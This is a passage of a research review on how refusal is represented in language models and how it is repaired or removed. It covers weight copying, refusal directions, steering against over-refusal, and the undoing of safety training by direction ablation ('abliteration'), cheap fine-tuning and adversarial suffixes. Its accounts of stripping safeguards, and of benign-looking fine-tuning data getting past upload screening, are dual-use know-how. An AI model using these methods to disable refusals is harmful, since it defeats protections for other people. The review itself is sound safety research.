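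Zong and colleagues asked which weights they had to copy from a safety-trained model to make its counterpart without that training refuse. They used two pairs of models, each with a shared architecture: RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a safety-tuned Llama with Llama 3.1 8B. They copied selected weights into the less safe model of each pair and counted how many harmful requests the resulting hybrid refused. They kept only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, and they checked every reply by hand.

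Copying the MLP weights restored much more refusal than copying the attention weights. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks.

| Copied weights | Model pair | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | RealSafe | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| MLP | RealSafe | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Attention | Llama | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | Llama | 21 | 4 | 17 |

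The difference held in a larger test on the RealSafe pair, where the hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 61 of 100 harmful requests and the one with copied attention weights refused 8. Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal, as that hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

To find out which layers mattered, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. They then combined blocks, each time adding the one that increased refusal most. The block of layers 8 to 11 was selected first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and they conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

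The evidence for the middle layers is weaker than the evidence for MLPs. In two of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 tied with other blocks on refusals restored, and came first only because the researchers broke ties by counting other safe replies. They tied with four other blocks at 3 refusals in one search and with every block at 0 in the other. In the two remaining searches on the Llama pair, they led by one refusal. On the 100 harmful requests, copying layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, while copying layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, more than the 61 from copying all seven.

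On TwinPrompt, the eight Llama blocks produced 21 refusals when copied together, but only 3 in total when copied one at a time. The model in the five-component example would behave similarly, because no single component could push the total above the threshold. This pattern is better explained by contributions from many layers that meet at a bottleneck than by a refusal module in layers 8 to 11.

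Copying weights shows which changes from safety training matter for refusal, but it may miss components that refusal depends on and that safety training left alone. For example, if attention heads already carried information about harmful words to the template tokens before safety training, copying the trained heads would change little. This could explain why Arditi and colleagues traced the refusal signal to attention heads while Zong and colleagues found that attention weights hardly mattered. Zong and colleagues say that their method shows where a model stores what it needs for refusal, not how it computes refusal. Refusal may also be spread across layers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues (2026) that models recognize when to refuse in different layers from those that carry out the refusal.

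### Features that wake when others are suppressed

A model may have been using a component even if disabling it changes nothing, because another component may take over. McGrath and colleagues named this form of self-repair the hydra effect in 2023. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found signs of this effect in refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), using sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

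For each of 861 harmful requests, researchers collected the features closest to the refusal direction and suppressed more and more of them until the model answered. They then discarded features that made little difference to the probability of the word "I", which often opens a refusal. This left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma across all the requests. Suppressing them made Llama answer 70% of the requests and Gemma 33%.

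Many of these features were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them, including 77 of the features in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Suppressing these inactive features still affected refusal. When Prakash and colleagues suppressed only the active ones, the number of requests that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372, and for Gemma it fell from about 280 to 103. They concluded that suppressing the active features had activated the inactive ones, which then sustained the refusal.

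In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on template tokens once the active features were suppressed, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The marker comes before the request, so features that become active there can't be responding to what the user asked. Some of the apparent repair in Llama may therefore be a side effect of altering the activations rather than a backup that detects harm. The features can still affect refusal, because activations on the marker can influence every later token. In Gemma, amplifying the dormant features on the opening marker made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful, and amplifying them further made it refuse to discuss meditation. In Llama, amplification only garbled the replies, which repeated the word "no".

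Suppressing hundreds of features could also stop a model from refusing simply by damaging it. To rule this out, Prakash and colleagues suppressed an equal number of randomly chosen active features for each request. Llama then answered no harmful requests and Gemma answered 5, so the original effect depended on which features they chose. What the features represent is less clear. Many had automatic descriptions about punctuation or programming, and when human annotators assigned harm categories to a sample of Llama's features, their labels matched the activation-based labels only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

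Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disabled component, may also explain why disabling six attention heads did not stop Llama 2 from refusing. It also helps explain why ablating a direction works better than disabling components. If a later layer writes the refusal signal again, ablation at every layer removes the new signal too. Because ablation works partly by acting at every layer, its success is a poor guide to where in the network the signal originates.

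### Refusal before safety training

Base models refuse quite often even without safety training, which is evidence against Arditi and colleagues' assumption that safety training creates refusal from nothing. It also weakens the case for looking for the mechanism in the weights that safety training changes. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 JailbreakBench requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to the chat models built on them. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

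Kissane and colleagues then tested whether the base and chat models use the same direction. They computed a direction from each model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and added each one to the base model's activations. Either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction also almost entirely stopped the base models from refusing. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism in these two families.

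The results for LLaMA 1 were different. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences, while its chat model, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction worked, but ablating the base model's did not. Adding the base model's direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. In this family, fine-tuning seems to have added a new refusal mechanism or substantially changed the old one.

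The difference could come from the training text. LLaMA 1's training text was collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the text for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may include refusals written by chatbots. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that neither of the two newer models was trained on unfiltered web text, so they may not be typical base models. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is also less capable in general, which could explain the result even if no chatbot refusals were in the training text.

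Refusal rates in base models also depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, which trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt was a plain exchange between a user and an assistant. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand. A base model predicts text, so it may refuse because it predicts that a polite assistant would. Another commenter suggested that it would probably refuse less if the prompt described a henchman instead.

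These results make refusal harder to locate, because in Qwen and Gemma the weights that safety training changed may only strengthen a mechanism that had already formed elsewhere during pretraining. Other models may differ. Reblitz-Richardson found a weak similarity between the base and chat directions in OLMo-3 7B, which looks more like the result for LLaMA 1 than the one for Gemma.

### The same training, run again

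If refusal had a fixed location in activation space, two models with the same architecture and training data should have similar refusal directions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on an existing collection of 1-billion-parameter models, which covers 25 mixtures of pretraining text with three runs each. Runs on the same mixture differ only in their random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the text. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models.

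The researchers sampled 20 replies from each model to 3,212 harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. For each pair of models, they correlated how often the two failed to refuse each request. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data mixture, and 0.779 for models from different mixtures. The requests that a model refuses therefore depend much more on the pretraining run than on the data. The automatic judge often counted refusals as compliance, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs.

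The refusal directions differed even more. Chang and colleagues computed them for 12 models, which came from three pretraining runs on the same mixture and four safety-training runs from each. Directions from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Directions from different runs were almost exactly at right angles, with an average similarity of −0.021 and no pair above 0.046 in absolute value. Ablating each model's own direction still worked in every case, raising the share of undisguised harmful requests that the models answered from 26% to 94% on average. Ablating a random direction, which the researchers tested in three of the models, changed the share by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

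Such a result is possible because pretraining doesn't tie a feature to any particular axis. One run may represent refusal along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0, but rotating the first model's activations by 90 degrees would align them. If the same rotation also aligns the rest of the two models' activations, the models have the same structure in different coordinates.

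Chang and colleagues looked for such a rotation using activations from pairs of runs on the same 512 instructions. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it is a stricter test than an arbitrary linear map. Bosco and Srinivasan, who had used the method to transfer refusal directions between architectures, point out in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) that a flexible map could construct the second model's refusal direction even if the two models shared nothing.

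After rotating one run's refusal direction into another run's activation space, Chang and colleagues ablated it there and measured the relative rise in harmful requests answered:

T = (rate with the other run's direction − rate before) / (rate with the model's own direction − rate before)

T is 1 if the other run's direction removes refusal as completely as the model's own, and 0 if it has no effect. If a model answers 30% of harmful requests before ablation, 90% after ablating its own direction and 60% after ablating the other run's direction, T is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.5. The table gives the average T over the 12 models.

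| Ablated direction | Average T |
|---|---|
| From the same pretraining run, with a different order of safety training | 1.01 |
| From another pretraining run, not rotated | 0.00 |
| From another pretraining run, rotated | 0.90 |
| From another run, with a rotation fitted to mismatched instructions | 0.04 |

In 11 of the 12 models, the rotated direction met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was a T of at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 higher than with the mismatched rotation. In the other model, T was 0.43. The mismatched rotation is a control, like a random direction. It shows that rotating a vector into the second model is not enough without a real correspondence between the two sets of activations.

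Bosco and Srinivasan found a similar correspondence between transformers and models that process text without attention. Removing the rotated direction made harmful requests more likely to succeed in every non-transformer architecture they tested, while removing a random direction rotated the same way had a much smaller effect. Some of the structure of refusal therefore seems to recur across training runs and even architectures, although its coordinates differ.

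The rotated direction does not exactly match the model's own. About half of the activations that Chang and colleagues used to fit the rotation came from template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. For one of the three runs, leaving these out lowered the similarity between the two directions from over 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30. Closer alignment didn't guarantee a stronger effect. Three models had a T of 0.90 to 1.20 with rotated directions whose similarity to any of the model's own candidate directions was only about 0.5, while three others had a T of 0.59 to 0.79 with a similarity above 0.9. Chang and colleagues concluded that refusal directions can be carried between runs, but the rotated direction is not necessarily the one the second model uses.

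They also tested where refusal can be read from the activations without editing them. For pairs of models from different runs on the same mixture, they checked whether the model whose activation on a request projected further onto its own refusal direction was also more likely to refuse that request. The correlation was only 0.10 at the layer and token that gave each model its best direction for ablation. It was 0.36 at a layer and token fixed for all 12 models, and 0.58 at the last template token in layer 13 of 16, on 72 new pairs.

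The best direction for ablation therefore comes from a different place in the model than the one where the direction best predicts what the model will do. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact did not show where to edit it. Part of the gap may arise because the two models in a pair had their best directions at different tokens. But even a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation between the models unexplained. The usual search for a refusal direction would also have missed layer 13, because it excludes the last fifth of the layers.

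## Can the direction be used to repair a model?

Developers could use the refusal direction to correct a model that refuses too much or too little, without retraining it. Such a fix has to change when the model refuses and leave its other behaviour alone, and developers need a way to check both on prompts they haven't tried. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) set a similar standard in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They call current methods "steering" and reserve "control" for cases where a developer could give a model a precise rule and be highly confident that the model would always follow it.

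Over-refusal is a good test case because a crude fix is easy to recognize. Ablating the refusal direction makes a model answer nearly everything, which fixes over-refusal but also removes the safeguard against harmful requests. A properly repaired model would explain how to kill a Python process but still decline to explain how to kill a person. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, tests both behaviors with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

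### Separating false refusal from true refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove only the mistaken refusals. They computed two vectors as differences in mean activations, using 128 prompts of each kind. The true-refusal vector is the difference between harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, like the direction of Arditi and colleagues. For the false-refusal vector, they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones from the OR-Bench-Hard benchmark that sound harmful and that the model was inclined to refuse.

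They then ablated each vector from Llama 2 7B. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused.

| Ablated vector | Harmful requests | Harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 85.2 |
| True refusal | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| False refusal | 53.9 | 0.0 |
| False refusal, minus its overlap with true refusal | 96.9 | 34.4 |

Ablating the false-refusal vector stopped over-refusal, but it also nearly halved the refusal of harmful requests, because the two vectors partly point the same way. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap. If w is the false-refusal vector and v̂ is the true-refusal vector scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

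w′ = w − v̂v̂ᵀw

Suppose v̂ is (1, 0), w is (3, 4) and a harmful request has the activation (10, 0). The direction of w is (0.6, 0.8), and ablating it turns the activation into (6.4, −4.8), so the true-refusal component falls from 10 to 6.4. The corrected vector w′ is (0, 4), which is at right angles to v̂, so ablating its direction leaves (10, 0) unchanged.

The corrected vector reduced over-refusal in all five models. The table shows percentages before and after ablation. The last column gives the percentage of harmful JailbreakBench requests that the model did not fully answer, according to the WildGuard classifier.

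| Model | OR-Bench-Hard requests refused | Harmful requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39.1 → 25.8 | 95 → 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 52.4 | 96 → 94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.2 → 34.4 | 97 → 95 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.5 → 73.3 | 98 → 96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3 → 69.5 | 95 → 95 |

Scores on MMLU and on school science questions changed by at most 1.1 points, partly because Wang and colleagues had discarded any candidate vector that strongly changed the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply.

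The repair worked less well on prompts from other collections. On OR-Bench-Hard, which had supplied the prompts for the vector, the share of harmless requests that the models answered rose by 13 to 51 percentage points. On OKTest, another over-refusal benchmark, the change ranged from −1 to +6 points. On 66 XSTest prompts that Llama 2 7B was especially likely to refuse, the share rose by 1.5 to 10.6 points in the other four models. For Llama 2 7B, it started at 13.6%, and the paper gives it as 57.6% after ablation in one place and 42.4% in another. Those two figures add up to 100%, so one is probably the refusal rate. The vector seems to capture something partly specific to OR-Bench-Hard, and Wang and colleagues expect that more varied prompts would improve the vector.

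Developers can also subtract only part of the overlap. With all of it subtracted, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, saying this was unsafe and unhygienic. With slightly less subtracted, it agreed to help but warned that losing their heads could harm the fish's health. With less still, it gave the instructions. Developers can therefore adjust how cautious a model is, but subtracting less also made the models answer harmful requests more often. The increase was smallest in Llama 2 13B, where the two vectors were already well separated.

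Adding the true-refusal vector back to compensate for any lost safety made Llama 2 7B refuse more harmful requests but lowered its scores on general benchmarks other than TruthfulQA. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as high as 64.6 because the steered model declined to answer more often, which the benchmark scores favourably.

*EmoRSS* (2026) studies over-refusal caused by emotion. Steering towards refusal increased refusal-related replies, and steering away from it reduced them. Both changes were larger than with random controls. This shows that the direction affects refusal, but showing that a repair is selective also requires evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

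### Steering only when a condition holds

Ablation applies the same operation to every prompt. Lee and colleagues instead add a refusal vector only when the prompt's activation meets a condition. They use a second vector c, the condition vector, which captures what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. For an activation x, the method computes

s = cos(x, projection of x onto c)

x′ = x + αv if s is above a threshold, and x′ = x otherwise

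v is the refusal vector, and α sets how strongly to add it. If c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5, the activation (3, 4) has an s of 0.6, so the method adds v. The activation (7, 24) has an s of 0.28 and stays unchanged. For some models the rule is reversed, and the method adds v when s is below the threshold. The software checks the condition once, when the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds v for every token of the reply.

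Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of Alpaca instructions. They tested it on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 other Alpaca instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones refused.

| Model | No steering | Always steered | Steered on the condition |
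|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

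Constant steering made most of the models refuse nearly everything, as Joad and colleagues also found. Adding the condition preserved most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts below 7%. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to refuse, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

The test was fairly easy, however. Its harmless prompts were Alpaca instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the low rate of harmless refusals doesn't show how the condition would handle a harmless question that sounds harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, so they closely resembled the test prompts. The threshold also needs tuning for each model, since good values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4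 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

Lee and colleagues also built conditions for narrower subjects, such as hate speech, legal opinions and health. By reversing the comparison, they made a model refuse everything outside one subject, including subjects they had not used to build the condition, such as gambling and financial advice. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because the prompts about hate speech differed more from the rest. Over-refusal is hard to correct for the same reason, since alarming but harmless requests are close to harmful ones. Disguised harmful requests are also difficult because they can look harmless, and the detector Latent Guard missed many that were persuasively worded.

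*Steering to Say No* (2026) extends steering to models that process images as well as text, and reports consistently low refusal rates for questions within a permitted subject and high rates for questions outside it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes two other selective methods. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering using both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, while SafeSwitch monitors the model's internal states and triggers refusal only when needed. *ALTSTEER* also argues that choosing when to steer does not determine what the reply should look like, and it steers models towards constructive alternatives after a refusal.

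Selective steering can also prevent unwanted changes in refusal when developers are trying to fix something else. In *IDEEA* (2026), an established method for making Llama 2 7B more truthful added the same direction for every question and raised refusals to 31% of all answers. Choosing a direction based on each input's activation avoided this increase.

### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3

Sparse autoencoders might allow a more precise repair, because researchers can change their features one at a time. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the 52 features active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, held each in turn at a high value, and measured how refusals changed on 250 test prompts. They then steered the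 model with the feature that increased refusal most.

The table compares steering at two strengths against a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. All figures are percentages. The unsafe and safe prompts come from WildGuard's test set, and the jailbreaks are conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering | System prompt |
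|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Jailbreak conversations that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Strong steering raised refusal of unsafe prompts by 38 percentage points and refusal of safe ones by 62. It also lowered the model's scores by 33 points on MMLU and 47 on GSM8K. The system prompt increased refusal less but hardly affected these scores.

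O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so extra refusals don't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C much more often than the others. To find out whether the damage was specific to refusal, they amplified a feature that made Phi-3 write about Western philosophy. Benchmark scores fell by as much or more, and the model generated the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss therefore seems to come from holding a feature at an unnaturally high value, whatever the feature represents. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B produced the same kind of trade-off.

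Gentler steering did better against adversarial suffixes. Holding two refusal features at a lower value reduced the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 8.0%, while the MMLU score fell by 4.6 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. This fits the evidence that suffixes work partly by suppressing the refusal signal, which a small amount of steering can restore. These results don't include over-refusal, so they show only some of the side effects.

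O'Brien and colleagues also tried steering only when a separate classifier judged a prompt unsafe. This avoided much of the damage because prompts judged safe went through the unmodified model. Refusal of unsafe prompts rose less than under constant steering, by 27.6 points compared with 37.7, because the classifier missed some of them.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Ablation does have one effect that needs no testing. Because r̂ has length one, r̂ᵀr̂ = 1, so the projection after ablation is

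r̂ᵀx′ = r̂ᵀx − (r̂ᵀr̂)(r̂ᵀx) = 0

This holds for every activation x. It also holds when developers write the change into the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies an internal vector z by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Ablating that result gives

Wz − r̂r̂ᵀWz = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)z

Replacing W with W − r̂r̂ᵀW has the same effect as ablating the layer's output on every prompt. If developers make this edit to everything that writes to the residual stream, no prompt can produce an activation with a component along r̂. Testing could never establish this, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited.

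Ablating a vector guarantees that the model's activations have no component along it, but does not guarantee what the model will write. Wang and colleagues ablated three vectors separately in Llama 2 7B, and each time the component was exactly zero. The model refused 7.0% of harmful requests after they ablated the true-refusal vector, 53.9% after the false-refusal vector and 96.9% after the corrected vector. The algebra is the same in all three cases, so only testing could show which edit was a repair.

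Wang and colleagues' correction also guarantees that ablating w′ leaves the component along v̂ unchanged, but only at the layer and token where they computed both vectors. At other layers, the true-refusal vector may point in a different direction, and every later layer computes on the altered activation. Testing is again needed to find out whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) learns to steer refusal under a null-space constraint, which makes a linear map send a chosen set of vectors to zero. If the map produces the steering vector and the chosen vectors are activations on harmless prompts, those prompts get no steering. The same is true for any linear combination of those activations, but it isn't guaranteed for other activations. For example, if the chosen activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 2, 0) also gets no steering, but a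 harmless prompt with the activation (5, 2, 1) may get some. Developers would still have to test whether their sample covers the harmless requests that users actually make.

Adding a vector changes the activations as exactly as removing one does, but its effect on behaviour varies more. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to models from three families on prompts the models would otherwise have accepted. Refusal rose greatly in the Llama model, moderately in the Qwen model and less in the Gemma model.

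Behavioural tests cover only a sample of possible requests. If a repaired model declines all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate also assumes that future requests resemble the test set, but people looking for a jailbreak search for requests that don't.

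### Removing a behaviour and installing one

Removing refusal is an easier test of understanding than installing reliable refusal. To refuse, a model must pick up signs of harm in the request, carry that information to the end of the prompt and begin a reply that declines. Breaking any of these steps stops the refusal. Removing the direction can therefore show that refusal depends on it without showing how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

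One fixed edit can make a model answer everything or refuse everything, because both behaviors treat all prompts alike. Reliable refusal has to vary with the request, so an edit that installs it must have the right effect on every kind of prompt. It must also succeed more often. Someone who wants a model without refusals may be satisfied if it answers nine requests in ten, but a safeguard that lets through one harmful request in ten is weak, because a user can reword a refused request and try again.

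Ablating one vector was enough to stop Llama 2 7B from refusing most harmful requests, but adding one vector made Hermes 2 Pro refuse nearly everything. When the vector was added only if a condition was met, Hermes 2 Pro refused few harmless prompts but still failed to refuse one in six harmful ones. Repairing over-refusal is harder than removing refusal entirely but easier than adding it selectively, because it removes refusal only for harmless prompts.

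*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that successfully adding a vector does not by itself establish reliable control through a single direction. Joad and colleagues go further and call such interventions "not suitable as principled safety mechanisms", because they reduce a varied internal structure to one coarse setting. They steered every prompt in the same way, so their criticism applies less directly to conditional steering. But in conditional steering, the refusal direction only produces the refusal. The condition vector has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the repair can be no more reliable than that distinction.

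## Who can undo such a fix?

A developer can use steering code to repair a model with the refusal direction, but the repair lasts only while that code runs alongside the model. Writing the projection into the weights makes the change permanent, and the edited model then runs in ordinary software. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. The edit involves no training, so nearly all the computing goes into running the model on example prompts to find a direction that works.

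"Permanent" here means that the change stays until someone alters the weights again, so how long it lasts depends on who can edit them. Wang and colleagues could write their repair for over-refusal into Llama 2's weights, and everyone who downloaded the result would get the repaired model. Any of those people could then write a different projection into the weights to remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. Removing refusals this way is common enough to have its own name, abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

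### What each kind of access allows

People reach a language model in roughly four ways, which give them very different powers over it.

| Kind of access | Can read activations and edit weights | Can train the model on chosen examples | Provider can filter, monitor or cut off use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning service | No | Yes, under the provider's rules | Yes |
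| Chat interface | No | No | Yes |

Someone who downloads a model's weights controls how it runs and can leave out the default system prompt that kept ablated Llama 2 models from answering most harmful requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that a provider hosting a model can add input filters, rate limits and monitoring, and can revoke a user's access. An open-weight developer can do none of this. In the paper's threat model, the developer acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. The attacker has unlimited time and computing power to try different directions and layers, and keeps whichever version works best.

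A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the same technical control over them as someone who downloads an open model's weights. The theft doesn't affect the provider's own copy, so ordinary customers still get the repaired model. But the provider can't send later repairs to the stolen copy or switch it off.

A fine-tuning service falls between these cases. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and hosts it for the customer to use. Customers can't see the model's activations, so they can't compute a refusal direction or ablate it, but training can have the same effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then answered nearly any harmful request, including kinds not in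 the examples.

A provider can screen the data customers upload, and Qi and colleagues tested that defence too. They wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first. A model trained on these also answered almost any harmful request. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing them. Both tests concern one service in 2023, and a provider has other defences, such as testing whether each customer's model still refuses harmful requests before making it available, or filtering the model's output.

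A chat interface accepts only text. An adversarial suffix can weaken the refusal signal, but only in the conversation that contains it. It doesn't change the weights or undo any repair the provider has made to them.

### Erasing a fix that lies along one direction

The case against such repairs is that anyone who finds the direction can erase them. Some algebra shows how complete the erasure is. Suppose a developer wants a layer to write more strongly along the refusal direction r̂. The layer multiplies an internal vector by a matrix W, and any change that adds output only along r̂ has the form r̂bᵀ, where b is a list of numbers that sets how much to add for each input. The repaired matrix is W + r̂bᵀ. Ablating r̂ from it gives

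W + r̂bᵀ − r̂r̂ᵀ(W + r̂bᵀ) = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The terms containing b cancel because r̂ᵀr̂ = 1, so ablating the repaired matrix gives the same result as ablating the unrepaired one, whatever b the developer chose. If r̂ is (1, 0) and the layer's output for some request is (2, 5), a repair might change it to (6, 5). Ablation turns both outputs into (0, 5).

Fixes that run as separate code, such as conditional steering, are even easier to undo, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without that code.

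Further projection can't undo a repair that removes a direction. If a developer ablates a false-refusal vector, the weights no longer contain any component along it. Few people would want to restore the over-refusal, and doing so would take new training or a copy of the original weights, which are usually still public.

The argument holds only if the person undoing the repair can find the right direction, and some of the directions that Joad and colleagues computed reversed few refusals. But someone who has the weights can compute another direction and check the replies again, so a poor first estimate causes little more than a delay. The repair must also lie along one direction. Some newer training methods, including that of Brugere and colleagues, are designed to make refusal survive the removal of any single direction.

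### Fine-tuning removed refusal first

People could already easily undo the safety training of open models before anyone had isolated a refusal direction. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained all three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model on machine-written harmful requests paired with harmful replies. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. They needed one graphics processor and spent less than $200.

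The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%) on a benchmark that Lermen and colleagues built, and the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned version refused 5 of 520 on an older benchmark, AdvBench. Training on harmful replies did not make the model worse on two tests of other abilities, as its accuracy rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense reasoning. It also mostly stopped refusing questions about copyright, which the training examples had left out.

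These results weaken the argument based on the single direction. Meta trained refusal into Llama 2 without trying to confine it to a single direction, and a modest amount of further training still removed it. Spreading a repair across the whole network would therefore not have protected it from someone with the weights. This fragility comes from access to the weights and would exist even if refusal had no direction.

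Ablation lowered both the price and the skill required. The published costs are upper limits, but $5 for ablation is far below $200 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also requires examples of harmful replies, and Lermen and colleagues withheld their dataset and altered weights to prevent reuse. Ablation needs only a list of harmful requests, and researchers had already published several for testing models, so withholding a dataset doesn't protect against it.

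### The comparison with a software patch

An edit along one direction can be a lasting fix when the people running the model benefit from it. A hospital that downloads a model edited to refuse fewer harmless requests has no reason to undo the edit, and neither does a school that wants a model to decline questions outside its subjects. Most people likewise keep security patches, which they could uninstall, because the patches protect them.

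A repair that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often protects other people from the user. The users it is meant to stop are the ones with a reason to remove it, so it is more like a speed limiter on a lorry than a security patch. Most drivers leave the limiter alone, but it doesn't stop a driver who is willing to disconnect it.

A software company can push an update to the machines that run its program, but a developer who finds a fault in an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Lermen and colleagues point out that a developer also can't reverse the release if a model later proves dangerous.

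When a provider keeps the weights private, its users cannot remove the repair or keep using an old version. The refusal direction could be a practical tool in that case. The obstacles are the side effects and missed requests seen in the repair experiments, as well as jailbreaks and fine-tuning access.

### Losing refusal by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The models gave more harmful replies after fine-tuning, though the change was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

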